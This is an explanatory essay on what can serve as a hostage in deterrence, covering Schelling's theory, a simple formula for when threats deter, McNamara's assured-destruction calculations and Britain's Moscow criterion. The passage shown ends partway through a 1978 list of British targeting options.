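# Cities, People and Territory as Hostages in Deterrence, from the Cold War to Stateless Groups and AI Systems

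## What makes something a hostage in deterrence

Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by making them expect that the act will leave them worse off. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each threatened the other's cities, with the people, factories and leaders inside them, and strategists called those cities hostages. A hostage in this sense is something an actor values, which another party can destroy and will spare if the actor holds back. Cities worked as hostages because no government can move them, hide them or quickly replace them. It is much less clear what could serve as a hostage against an armed group that governs no land, or against an AI system that can run as many copies on many computers.

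Long before bombers, rulers who distrusted each other and had no court above them to enforce a promise could each hand over people they cared about. Whoever then broke the agreement left his own hostages at the other's mercy. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, listed this among several old devices for making agreements without trust, along with drinking wine from the same glass to show it wasn't poisoned. He described the nuclear "balance of terror" as the same institution on a huge scale, except that a government could now hold an enemy's children hostage while they lived at home, thousands of miles away. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, made the claim a little more cautiously, calling a standoff between two retaliatory forces equivalent to an exchange of hostages "in some ways".

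The Belfer Center's *Schelling helped stop Cold War turning very hot* retells one of Schelling's puzzles, in which hostages restrain the side that sends them. The Soviets fear an American surprise attack, and an American president wants to convince them that none is coming. The president could send every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia for a year. No president would then dare to strike first, because of what the parents would do. If the parents refuse, the president can instead let the Soviets build enough weapons to survive an American attack and retaliate, making American cities the hostages.

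### The power to hurt

Schelling set out the theory behind this in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). An army can use brute force to take a hill, hold a port or disarm the other side. Whether it succeeds depends on relative strength, not on what the enemy wants. An army can also hurt people. Apart from revenge and sport, this is useful only for coercion, which means making someone choose differently to avoid the pain. The deaths might look much the same in both cases, but in Schelling's example, hunting down the Comanche to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion.

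A story he takes from Herodotus shows the difference between the two more clearly. Hippias, the tyrant of Athens, was under siege in the Acropolis with a strong position and plenty of food, and Herodotus thought the besiegers would have gone home after a while. Then they caught the defenders' children leaving the country. Hippias accepted terms and agreed to leave Attica within five days, although the besiegers were no stronger than before.

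They could bargain with the children only because the children were still alive. An army has to use brute force for it to succeed, but the power to hurt works through the threat of damage still to come, and a kidnapper who has killed the captive has nothing left to trade. The same reasoning lay behind the 1962 proposal by the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to aim at Soviet forces in a nuclear war and spare the cities. Schelling remarks that certain death may stun a man but gives him no choice to make. A threat therefore also needs what the literature calls an assurance, a stated or implied promise to spare the hostage if the other side holds back.

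Coercion also needs some overlap of interests. If each side enjoyed only the other's suffering, neither would agree to spare the other in return for a concession. Coercion also needs a target who can respond to the threat. *The Diplomacy of Violence* compares the coercer to a motorist pushing into a junction, who relies on the other driver to care about his own car or limbs, to see the danger, and to have control of the wheel, so "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle."

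For most of history an army had to win before it could hurt a whole nation in this way, because the enemy's troops stood between it and the enemy's people. Germany's V-2 rockets could fly over the armies in the Second World War, but they carried too little explosive to decide the war. Nuclear weapons let either superpower wreck the other's society without first beating its forces, even while losing. Entire populations therefore became hostages in peacetime.

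Strategists distinguish countervalue targeting, which aims at what a society values, above all its cities, people and industry, from counterforce targeting, which aims at an enemy's weapons and military forces. They also distinguish deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, terms that *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) adapts from the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm something the adversary values if it commits a forbidden act. Deterrence by denial means making the act unlikely to succeed, for instance by hardening likely targets. Only punishment needs a hostage. The American threat to kill a hundred million Soviet citizens was almost purely punishment, since, as Schelling noted, those deaths would have done nothing to stop a Soviet attack.

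### When the threat works

Punishment works, when it does, on an actor who compares two futures. Write g for what the actor gains by acting, and L for what it loses if the threatener destroys the hostage, both in the same units and both as the actor itself values them. Let p1 be the chance of losing the hostage if the actor goes ahead. Let p0 be the chance of losing it anyway, even if the actor holds back. Going ahead is then worth g − p1 × L on average, and holding back is worth −p0 × L. The threat deters the actor when holding back comes out better, which is to say when

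(p1 − p0) × L > g

Suppose the gain is 10, the hostage is worth 100, and the actor expects to lose it half the time after a transgression, so p1 = 0.5. If p0 = 0.1, acting adds 40 to the expected loss for a gain of 10, and the threat works. If p0 rises to 0.45, acting adds only 5 to the expected loss, so the threat fails, even though the actor values the hostage as much as before and the threatener is just as likely to retaliate. The tipping point is p0 = 0.4.

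The strength of a threat depends on the difference between p1 and p0, as well as on L. Suppose the threatener builds a larger arsenal and p1 rises to 0.9. If the build-up also persuades the other side that an attack is probably coming regardless, so that p0 rises to 0.85, the product is 5 again and the larger arsenal has not strengthened deterrence. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that extra nuclear capability may give its owner more reason to strike first, so the other side trusts the offer of restraint less and may decide to strike first itself. That last step corresponds to a larger g in the formula, because striking first now also avoids some losses.

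Schelling had derived a special case in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In one of the book's games, a player who complies with a threat gets 0, a player who defies it and escapes gets 1, and a player who defies it and is punished gets −X. The threatener commits to punishing defiance with probability π. Defiance is then worth (1 − π) − πX, which is less than 0 when π is greater than 1/(1 + X). This is the same inequality with p0 set to zero, a gain of 1, and a loss of 1 + X, the drop from 1 to −X. If X is 99, any chance of punishment above one in a hundred is enough. Schelling argued that someone might threaten less than certain punishment because threats sometimes fail for reasons nobody foresaw, and carrying them out hurts the threatener too, so the smallest sufficient threat is best. He then added the danger of punishment despite compliance, which puts p0 above zero. A robber's gun may go off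 before the victim can hand over the money, and a guard dog may bite people who are not trespassing.

The formula organizes the factors in deterrence, but no one can measure its values for a real government. Both probabilities are the actor's own beliefs, so a threat the actor never hears of doesn't change p1. The formula also assumes that the actor compares expected values and acts on the result. It is useful because it separates several ways a threat can fail and shows that denial, which makes the act less likely to benefit the actor, lowers g and doesn't involve the hostage.

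### Five questions to ask of any hostage

Trager and Zagorcheva list what has to be true for punishment to deter. The threatened party must understand the threat, and costs and benefits must have enough influence on its decisions. The deterrer must be able to put at risk something the adversary values, and the adversary must value it more than what it expects to gain by acting. The threat and the promise of restraint must both be credible, which requires that the deterrer can carry out the threat and would not, over the long run, be worse off for doing so. Put together with Schelling's account, the list comes down to five questions about any supposed hostage:

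1. Do the people who decide value it?
2. Can the threatener reach it?
3. Will the threatener spare it if they hold back?
4. Can they cheaply replace, move or copy it?
5. Can the threatener destroy it without destroying something it values itself?

The L in the formula belongs to the decision-maker, who may not be the person harmed. During the first German raids on London in 1940, Churchill worried that Londoners might panic. The bombs were pure pain to Londoners, but to the government, as *The Diplomacy of Violence* describes it, they were a source of inefficiency that made people late for work or afraid to go, and a few casualties were not going to change Churchill's decisions. A threat against a population restrains a government only to the extent that the government cares about the harm or has to answer to people who do.

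Reach determines how high p1 can go. The threatener needs to know where the thing is and be able to hit it. Critics of deterring terrorists often say that terrorists lack a "return address", a known place or asset against which a state could retaliate. The ability to hit the target also has to survive the other side's first strike. Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive. In his missile example, a country needs 100 missiles left to retaliate adequately, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles. To prevent adequate retaliation, the attacker needs a little over 200 missiles if the country starts with 200, more than 800 if it starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800. So a larger retaliatory force on each side can keep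 the other's cities more securely hostage, contrary to the assumption that fewer weapons mean more safety.

A target may doubt that it will be spared for several reasons. The threatener may want to attack anyway, may misread a radar screen, or may accept one concession and then demand another. A second enemy may also not consider itself bound by the first one's promise. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that such doubts help explain why strong states' coercive demands succeed only about a third of the time. In nuclear disputes with South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, he finds an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the accompanying promise less so. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, also treat a credible promise as a separate requirement, and argue that its credibility depends on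 the challenger's power and reputation for restraint.

Pauly's cases, though, are mostly about making a state give something up, which Schelling called "compellence". He thought the promise was harder to believe there than in ordinary deterrence, because a government that yields once cannot be sure that another demand won't follow. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observed that time helps make the promise believable in deterrence, because every day that one side stays back and the other does not shoot confirms the bargain.

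A valuable thing within an enemy's reach is still a poor hostage if its owner can move it away. The Cheyenne were hard to punish in the seasons when their ponies could live on grass, so General Sheridan planned his 1868 campaign for the winter, when they could not move their animals and villages. An air force can hide its bombers, disperse them or keep some in the air, but nobody can do any of this with a city such as Chicago, Schelling's example. Movement lowers p1, while replacement and copying lower L. If the owner of a thing worth 100 keeps a spare that reduces the loss to 5, even certain destruction will not outweigh a gain of 10.

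Retaliation often harms the threatener too. It may kill the threatener's own citizens, ruin a trading partner or bring a further blow in return, and an adversary who knows this will doubt that it is coming. But Slantchev (2014) argues in *National Security Strategy* that, contrary to the common view, a threat can be credible even if it would hurt the threatener as much as the target or more. Schelling gives the example of the chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, whom the London police leave alone because they believe he would set off the explosive in his pocket, killing himself along with them. Most governments cannot convince others that they are so willing to destroy themselves, and the more of its own property a threatener would have to destroy, the more it must do beforehand to make its threat believable.

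Because the terms multiply, good answers to the other questions do not make up for one very bad answer. Even an extremely valuable hostage restrains nobody if the threatener cannot reach it or will probably destroy it anyway.

### Military targets, human shields and tripwires

Armies threaten many things that are not hostages, such as missile silos. A silo matters to its owner mainly for what it can do in a war, and destroying it leaves the owner weaker. Threatening it can therefore backfire, because a government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to fire them first. Threatening a city does not create that reason. Schelling concluded that a weapon that can hurt only people, and cannot damage the other side's striking force, is "profoundly defensive", since its possessor gains nothing by using it first. His conclusion concerns surprise attack between two nuclear powers, and he warned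 that it might not hold in other kinds of conflict.

Whether a target is a military obstacle or a hostage depends as much on the attacker's purpose as on the target itself. French infantrymen at Verdun were a military obstacle if Germany wanted to remove them from the field, but closer to hostages if it wanted to make France give up rather than lose more sons and fathers. A target can also be both, as with a tank factory that employs half a town.

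Human shields resemble hostages, and *The Diplomacy of Violence* treats the two together, but they differ in who decides whether to do the harm. A hostage-taker has to decide after the forbidden act, whereas with a shield the decision falls to the attacker. During the Korean War, according to reports that Schelling cites, North Korean and Chinese forces housed prisoners of war near strategic targets to discourage bombing by United Nations aircraft. The other side valued the prisoners, but the captors had no threat to carry out or promise to keep. If the aircraft attacked, their own bombs would kill the prisoners, and if they stayed away, the prisoners would be safe from the bombs. A shield can also undermine someone else's threat by placing what the threatener values beside what the threatener would like to destroy, which changes the answer to the fifth question from yes to no.

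A tripwire force is a small body of troops stationed where an invader cannot avoid it, so that attacking it draws in the much larger power behind it. The standard example is the Western garrison in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. Schelling put it at 7,000 American troops, or 12,000 Allied troops in all, and asked what they could do against the Red Army. He answered, "Bluntly, they can die." According to a history hosted by the CIA, the two infantry battle groups that made up most of the American garrison trained more in 1960 as tension over the city rose, with extra work on riot control and urban combat. Slantchev distinguishes two effects of stationing American troops in Europe. An attacker would have had to come in such strength that its intentions were unmistakable, and the deaths of so many Americans would have made it very hard for Washington to stay out.

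Soviet society, not the garrison, was therefore the hostage whose loss was meant to frighten Moscow. The soldiers raised p1, the chance that a move on Berlin would end in that society's destruction. From the American side, the garrison looks more like the pledges of the ancient world, because the United States had placed several thousand of its own people within an enemy's reach and could not easily abandon the city without abandoning them.

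## How McNamara counted people and factories

When Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961, the United States already had a plan for destroying Soviet society, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), but nobody had settled how much destruction was needed to deter an attack. A briefing text from that September, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), describes the plan as "the optimum employment of the US atomic delivery forces" in the opening attack on the Soviet bloc and China. The plan aimed thousands of weapons at more than a thousand targets.

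In June 1961, as the Berlin crisis was building, the Joint Chiefs estimated that an attack with the full American force would kill about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) describes a briefing President Kennedy received a month later, which put the dead after one month at 67 million in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China. The two estimates of Soviet deaths differed by 41 million, at least partly because the briefers assumed that a Soviet surprise attack had hit American bomber bases first, which would have left fewer weapons for the reply.

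### The war plan in 1964

Three years into McNamara's tenure, the nuclear war plan was more flexible but hardly smaller. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) describes a June 1964 review of the plan's guidance by the Joint Staff, the officers who work for the Joint Chiefs. The president could choose among five options, two for striking first on warning of a Soviet attack and three for retaliating. Only the largest retaliatory option added cities and industry to the military targets. It was meant to remove the Soviet Union "from the category of a major industrial power" and destroy it as a "viable" society.

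The Joint Staff judged that destroying 70 percent of the Soviet Union's industrial floor space, along with the plan's other targets, would be enough to make the country no longer "viable". They also raised the possibility of using "population loss as the primary yardstick", with industrial damage secondary. It is still unclear whether the plan ever used this measure.

The guidance required a 90 percent chance of severe damage for most targets and 95 percent for the most urgent ones, such as bomber bases and missile sites. Raising the requirement even slightly can take many more weapons. For example, if one warhead has a 70 percent chance of wrecking its target and warheads fail independently, two give a 91 percent chance (1 − 0.3²), which meets the lower standard. Meeting the higher standard takes a third warhead, which raises the chance to 97 percent.

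Most of this targeting was counterforce. As late as 1969, planners assigned only 11 percent of strategic forces to urban and industrial targets. But the Joint Staff wanted to keep the attack on cities in a separate option, because including it every time "could dictate automatically the destruction of US urban industrial areas by the enemy." They also implicitly reserved the Polaris missiles for cities, since submarines at sea were the most likely to survive a Soviet first strike. These were sensible ways to treat cities as hostages, but even the smallest option in the 1969 plan sent about 1,750 nuclear weapons against Soviet nuclear forces. A government under an attack that large might well not have noticed that its cities were being spared.

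### Sparing cities to keep them as hostages

McNamara had tried to build a strategy on sparing cities. In February 1962 his analysts compared several possible courses of a nuclear war in 1966. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962), a Soviet surprise attack on both American forces and cities would kill 75 million Americans. If the Soviets attacked only military targets, and burst their weapons in the air over the unprotected ones, 25 million would die. In the cases where the United States also struck only military targets, the analysts assumed it would hold back its newest Polaris missiles for "war termination bargaining". Firing those missiles at Soviet cities would kill another 30 to 35 million people, so the analysts had roughly that many hostages in mind.

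That June, McNamara made the idea public in a commencement address at Ann Arbor, Michigan, which became known as the "No Cities" speech. He said that the main military aim in a nuclear war should be "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population." The United States would keep enough force in reserve to destroy the enemy's society if driven to it, which would give an opponent "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities." He also criticised small national nuclear forces aimed at cities, saying that using one against a major power would be suicide and that the alliance needed central control of its weapons. The strategy required that control because an ally who bombed Moscow on the first day would have destroyed a city that Washington needed to hold hostage.

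Schelling thought the speech was a real innovation, but he traced its idea to Archidamus, a king of Sparta some 2,400 years earlier, in the passages from *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026) reprints. Archidamus advised his countrymen to leave their enemy's land untouched for as long as possible and to think of it as a hostage, "all the more valuable the better it is looked after."

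Schelling also saw that McNamara's speech joined two separate ideas. A country attacks the enemy's missiles, a strategy called counterforce, to protect its own cities, and it spares the enemy's cities to keep them as hostages. It could do either without the other, and attacking the missiles makes it harder to use the cities as hostages. Bargaining over cities needs an enemy who can see what is happening, control his forces and perhaps talk. A huge attack on those forces would be noisy and might wreck his command system. It would also put pressure on him to fire his remaining missiles before he lost them.

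Hardly anyone welcomed the speech. Peace groups accused McNamara of making nuclear war acceptable, and some military hard-liners said he was making it look soft to the Soviets. The French suspected that he had designed the doctrine to be incompatible with their own force. Some analysts made what seems to me the best objection on the list, if a

 technical one: the doctrine made sense only for the stronger side, yet it depended on the weaker side to show the same restraint.

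The Pentagon abandoned the strategy mostly because of its cost. After the speech, leaders of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, asked for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles. William Kaufmann, a close McNamara aide, recalled in an interview quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) that McNamara kept asking him, "What's the ceiling on this thing?" There was no ceiling because, as Michael Krepon explains in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011), the more Soviet weapons the United States could destroy, the more the Soviets could be expected to build. Krepon adds that many important military targets were in or near cities anyway. By September 1963, General Leon Johnson was telling Kennedy that the United States could do nothing to avoid unacceptable damage in a nuclear war.

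### The assured-destruction criterion

McNamara had already put numbers on an alternative in a memo to Kennedy of 21 November 1962, which *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001) quotes at length. He asked how much destruction the United States had to be able to inflict to deter a deliberate nuclear attack. He conceded that nobody could answer precisely, but thought it "reasonable to assume" that killing 25 percent of the Soviet population, then 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would end the Soviet Union as a national society. He argued that any industrialised nation would find that intolerable, so the prospect should deter it. He would approve offensive weapons beyond those needed for this only if they helped to limit damage to the United States.

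He called this ability "assured destruction". The word "assured" was important because American forces had to be able to do the damage even after a Soviet first strike. McNamara's memorandum to President Johnson, *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (Department of Defense, 1965), says the country must have this ability whatever it costs. The same paragraph says that officials "cannot and need not state with precision" how much damage it involves.

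The figures changed over the decade. Krepon gives the early version as 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry. Another version, which the National Security Archive cites, was 30 percent of the population, 50 percent of industry and 150 cities. The final criterion was 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, later said that these figures were McNamara's judgment and that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted them.

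Their office also calculated how many warheads it would take. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarises the results, which McNamara used in his January 1968 statement to Congress. A hundred one-megaton warheads, each with the force of a million tons of TNT, would kill about 37 million people and destroy 59 percent of industry. McKinzie and colleagues reproduce an earlier McNamara table that extends to larger attacks, of up to 1,600 warheads. Its assumptions differ, so its figures do not continue the 1968 series.

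| Calculation | One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 1968 | 200 | 21% | 72% |
| Earlier | 100 | 11% | 50% |
| Earlier | 200 | 19% | 65% |
| Earlier | 400 | 28% | 74% |
| Earlier | 800 | 39% | 77% |
| Earlier | 1,200 | 45% | 79% |
| Earlier | 1,600 | 49% | 80% |

In both sets of figures, later warheads do less damage than earlier ones. In the 1968 figures, the first hundred warheads kill 15 percent of the population and destroy 59 percent of industry, while the second hundred kill another 6 percent and destroy another 13 percent. That is about 370,000 deaths per warhead in the first hundred and about 150,000 in the second. In the earlier table, the first hundred warheads kill 250,000 people each, while the last 800 kill about 30,000 each and together destroy another 3 percent of industry.

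The curve flattens because people and factories cluster. A planner who wants the most deaths per warhead starts with the biggest cities and works down to small towns, each of which still takes a whole warhead. McNamara pointed out that beyond about 850 delivered warheads, the United States would be attacking towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Industrial damage levels off sooner than deaths because factories were more concentrated than people. Much of the population lived outside cities, so in the earlier table 1,600 warheads kill 70 percent of city dwellers but only 49 percent of the whole population.

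The method was harder to apply to China, where about 84 percent of the population was rural. In a 1964 review, the Joint Staff considered a requirement to kill 30 percent of all Chinese, or 212 million people. They found that this would take an "exorbitant weight of effort", because each extra weapon achieved much less after the top 30 cities. So the officers proposed a test based on what the weapons could more easily destroy, with 30 cities, 30 percent of the urban population and half of industrial floor space. By their own figures, that comes to roughly 34 million deaths. They concluded that China would then "no longer be a viable nation".

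The estimates of industrial damage also depended on definitions. McNamara's 1965 memorandum reports lower industrial damage than the year before at every level of attack, although Soviet factories were just as vulnerable. The main reason was that his staff had changed what they counted. They had previously given extra weight to war industries, which stood close together, so a few weapons appeared to destroy a large share of industry. In 1965 they counted only gross industrial product.

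### What the percentages left out

War planners estimated damage from blast and ignored fire, although a nuclear explosion over a city can start fires across a wide area. According to Krepon, the criterion counted people killed by immediate effects, which leaves out anyone who would die later from radiation, untreated injuries or hunger.

Some of the calculations depended on how much shelter from fallout people were assumed to have. In the earlier McNamara table, 400 warheads would kill 68 million people with the limited protection the Soviets then had, and 51 million if they built shelters nationwide. The February 1962 estimates assumed that about 80 percent of Americans and Soviets would have improvised protection. The analysts noted that casualties would be 50 to 80 percent higher without it.

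The damage table assumes that people stay in their cities, but they could leave before an attack. A Pentagon contractor considered this problem in a classified 1979 study, which McKinzie and colleagues describe. American intelligence believed that the Soviets planned to evacuate people beyond a ring about 15 kilometres deep around each major city. The contractor reasoned that if the United States really meant to threaten the population, it would have to find the evacuees and aim at them, which would take better intelligence and possibly more weapons.

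In 2001, McKinzie and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, redid the calculation with modern population maps and weapons. Their first scenario was an attack by one Trident submarine carrying 192 warheads of 475 kilotons each. For every cell on a population grid, they added up the people living within four kilometres. They then targeted the cells with the highest totals, keeping the aimpoints eight kilometres apart. Because a missile can spread its eight warheads over only a limited area, they assumed that its targets had to lie within 200 kilometres of each other. A second scenario used 150 land-based missiles with one 300-kiloton warhead each.

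The estimated death toll depended heavily on the model of the explosions. For the submarine attack with air bursts, the estimate was 17.6 million deaths if everyone was in a reinforced-concrete building, 34.9 million with a standard blast model, and 54.3 million with a model of mass fires. McNamara's 1962 threshold was a quarter of the population, which was 38 million people in Russia at the time of the study. The same 192 warheads would fall short of it under the first two models and exceed it by about 16 million under the third.

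They then asked how many 475-kiloton weapons it would take to threaten a quarter of each country's people. This time they drew circles that did not overlap, each nine kilometres in radius, the distance within which the fire model predicts mass fires. Threatening Russia took 51 weapons, the United States 124, China 368 and Britain 19. The Russian figure is far below McNamara's hundreds, but the two are only loosely comparable. Russia had far fewer people than the Soviet Union, and the count treats everyone inside a circle as lost and makes no allowance for weapons that fail. The count supports McNamara's broader point, that a few well-placed weapons can put an enormous number of city dwellers at risk, better than it supports any particular number.

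### A theory of Soviet fear or a ceiling on the arsenal

The percentages measure how much of the Soviet population and industry American weapons could destroy, but not how much Soviet leaders cared about losing them. McNamara claimed that no industrialised nation would accept such losses, which is plausible but isn't specific to the Soviet leadership. Later administrations tried to target what those leaders seemed to value, including their own control of the country.

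In the 1996 interview, Kaufmann said the criterion "was a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily," and called assured destruction "what I tend to think of as a white lie." He was recalling events from three decades earlier, but the budgets fit his account. According to the 1965 memorandum, the armed services asked for $50.5 billion for strategic forces over five years, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. Krepon quotes McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who wrote that McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number acceptably large. The Air Force proposals ranged from 2,400 to 10,000.

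The planning level also seems to have been based on the damage curve rather than on what would deter Soviet leaders. On the 1968 figures, 200 delivered warheads meet the final criterion, killing 21 percent of the population and destroying 72 percent of industry. Yet McNamara's staff planned around 400 megatons, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine they wanted bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each to be able to deliver that much. McKinzie and colleagues place the "knee" of the damage curve, where extra weapons start to add little, at the same 400. The knee depends on the sizes of Soviet cities and would have been in the same place however easily Soviet leaders were frightened.

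Meanwhile, the Strategic Air Command kept planning to attack military forces. Russell Dougherty, a former commander, insisted that "we never targeted cities", but granted that strikes on military targets would have killed tens of millions of civilians. His claim is hard to reconcile with the urban-industrial option in the 1964 guidance. The SIOP never contained an option that matched assured destruction. McNamara later said that he and the president could have improvised one, and admitted that he "never did modify the SIOP to reflect realistic alternatives." Soviet leaders therefore had good reason to fear for their cities, regardless of the percentage McNamara gave Congress.

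McNamara's ceiling did rest on an idea of what was enough. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* of November 1966, he wrote that the threat must hold even in a crisis, when the alternatives to starting a nuclear war might look terrible to Moscow. The gain from attacking first could then be very large, so the threatened loss had to be larger still. If 20 percent of the population was far more than any Soviet government would risk, it hardly mattered whether the true threshold was 5 percent or 15. On this reading, the criterion was a generous upper bound that helped McNamara refuse requests for more missiles, and was never meant to identify the point at which Soviet leaders would be deterred.

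The defence fails when people mistake the bound for a measurement, as they did. A critique published by Brookings (2012) says a generation of American officials learned this method, which seemed to answer "how much is enough" with "apparent mathematical precision". McNamara encouraged that impression in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, where he said that 400 delivered weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. The calculation was serious, but it covered only cities and warheads.

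### Szilard's price list

Assured destruction also threatened the same punishment for every attack, the destruction of the whole society. That threat might be believable after an attack on the United States but was much less so after an attack on a small ally. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had encouraged the building of the atomic bomb, took a different approach in his April 1958 draft, *On the Possibility of a Pax Russo-Americana in a Stable Atomic Stalemate*. He started from the fact that each superpower could destroy the other "to any desired degree", which implied that a government could choose to do only limited damage.

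Anne-Marie Slaughter recounts Szilard's proposal in her introduction to the 2020 edition of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). If the Soviet Union invaded a country the United States had promised to protect, the United States would destroy one Soviet city of "appropriate size". It would publish a "price list" in advance, showing how many people the Soviet Union would lose for attacking each country. Szilard accepted that the Soviets would probably destroy an equivalent American city in return. He thought the willingness to bear that loss would show resolve and so strengthen the threat.

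In theory, the list is tidier than McNamara's criterion because it sets each loss just above the expected gain and the threatener keeps all its other hostages alive for later. But an American president would have to give up, say, Cleveland for a country most Clevelanders have never visited. The other side may also decide that some losses are worth accepting.

Slaughter attributes Schelling's disagreement with Szilard to concern for humanity. Schelling wanted leaders to gain influence from nuclear weapons without using them, and a published schedule of penalties in human lives would erode the feeling that holds them back. Schelling's own account of limited war suggests a more practical difficulty, although the passages in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) don't discuss Szilard. Schelling observed there that countries tend to respond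 to an offence in kind, for example by restricting diplomats when their own are restricted. He also argued that both sides can recognise "no nuclears" as a limit without negotiating, whereas a limit of ten leaves everyone asking why not eleven. Szilard's schedule would abandon that simple limit with the first strike, and after each side had destroyed one city, the two governments would have to agree, in the middle of a war, that they were even.

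## Moscow and the Soviet leadership as targets

McNamara based his percentages on the assumption that Soviet leaders could not bear to lose a fifth of their population. Many Western officials suspected that those leaders cared much more about their own lives and power. The leaders answered to no voters, had dug bunkers for themselves, and had surrounded Moscow with missile defences. On this view, a threat against a dictatorship should target its rulers.

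A ruler values his own life, so he seems to pass the first test of a hostage, but he does worse than a city on some of the others. He can go underground or board an aircraft, and killing him would remove the person who would have to call off the war.

### A force sized for one city

Britain settled on Moscow partly because it lacked the means to threaten much else. In the late 1950s the Joint Inter-service Group for the Study of All-out War (JIGSAW), a military group, studied the effects of bombing on countries in the Second World War. It estimated that a nation would break down if an attack affected half its people or three-quarters of its city dwellers. By one of its calculations, doing this to the Soviet Union would take 300 to 500 one-megaton warheads.

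*Unacceptable Damage* (Ainslie, 2013) uses declassified files to trace how the requirement shrank. A second committee picked 40 cities. Its chairman thought the number arbitrary and proposed 10, but the Royal Air Force thought that was too few. The Treasury favoured a low figure because it would cost less, and ministers settled on 15.

In 1962 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government, scored Soviet cities on population, economic importance, government offices, military command posts and telecommunications. Moscow came top. The committee concluded that losing 20 major cities would be unacceptable to the Soviets. Losing the five largest might also be enough, because it would put them at an "unacceptable disadvantage in relation to the United States". This five-city version became known as the Moscow criterion. The committee deliberately ignored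 psychological and political factors, although it was estimating what would deter the Soviets.

Still, the reasoning suited a small power. The Soviet Union had less to gain from defeating Britain than from defeating the United States, so a smaller loss might outweigh the gain. The reasoning also suited the four Polaris missile submarines Britain later built, one of which was always on patrol. In 1965 officials expected a single boat to deliver 13 of its 16 missiles, enough for Moscow, Leningrad and five or six other cities, and expected to need two boats for twenty cities. Michael Quinlan, a senior defence official who shaped much of British nuclear policy, later admitted that planners had mostly worked out what the force could do and then asked whether that was enough.

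### Missile defences and Chevaline

The interceptors around Moscow threatened this arrangement. As RUSI's *Britain's Deterrent and the 'Moscow Criterion'* explains, the Americans planned to saturate the area with warheads, but Britain could not do this with one submarine on patrol. A 1972 treaty limited such defences but left Moscow's in place. In 1973 a British official put the chance of 12 warheads getting through at between 45 and 88 percent. The British wanted to be sure of penetrating the defences even without American help, which an aide to Henry Kissinger, quoted by the National Security Archive, called an extreme "go it alone scenario".

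Britain could have targeted cities other than Moscow. Hermann Bondi, the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser, suggested in 1971 that the loss of Riga or Odessa might be enough to deter an attack on Britain alone. A colleague asked whether he would want to explain to the French that Britain had designed its force to have a 50 percent chance of destroying Riga.

In 1972 the Chiefs of Staff argued that the Soviets had shown what they valued most by choosing what to defend. Any force that could penetrate those defences could therefore destroy something the Soviets considered highly important. The chiefs accepted that threatening undefended cities might deter just as well, but thought this would be hard to prove. They made "penetrability" their overriding test, although they noticed that the Soviets were building a command system meant to survive the loss of Moscow, which might make the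 city less important.

The Chevaline upgrade was intended to meet this test by adding decoys to Polaris, so that the interceptors would face more objects than they could deal with. It did not enter service until 1982. From 1976 until then, planners could guarantee the required damage to Moscow only when two submarines were at sea. When there was only one, as was often the case, they had plans to attack five or ten undefended cities instead, which British officials considered second best. Quinlan accepted this as a stopgap while the Soviets knew that an improvement was coming, but not as a permanent policy. It is impossible to tell whether the threat to other cities deterred the Soviets any less, since they may never have wanted to attack Britain alone.

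### The lesser targets of 1978

By October 1977 Denis Healey, the Chancellor, disliked Chevaline's rising cost, and David Owen, the Foreign Secretary, did not believe that Britain had to be able to destroy Moscow. They and the prime minister, James Callaghan, agreed to a study of whether this requirement was still valid. Officials turned it into a study, led by the diplomat Antony Duff, of what a replacement for Polaris should be able to do.

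Duff's group used two tests of unacceptable damage. The destruction could outweigh whatever the Soviets would gain by removing Britain from the scene or taking its resources, or it could leave them unable to compete with the United States and China for a considerable time. The group offered these alternatives:

- Option 1: command centres, including bunkers, inside and outside Moscow
- Option 2: Moscow, Leningrad and two other big cities
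- Option 3a: ten cities, excluding Moscow
- Option 3b: one warhead on each of 30 targets, excluding Moscow

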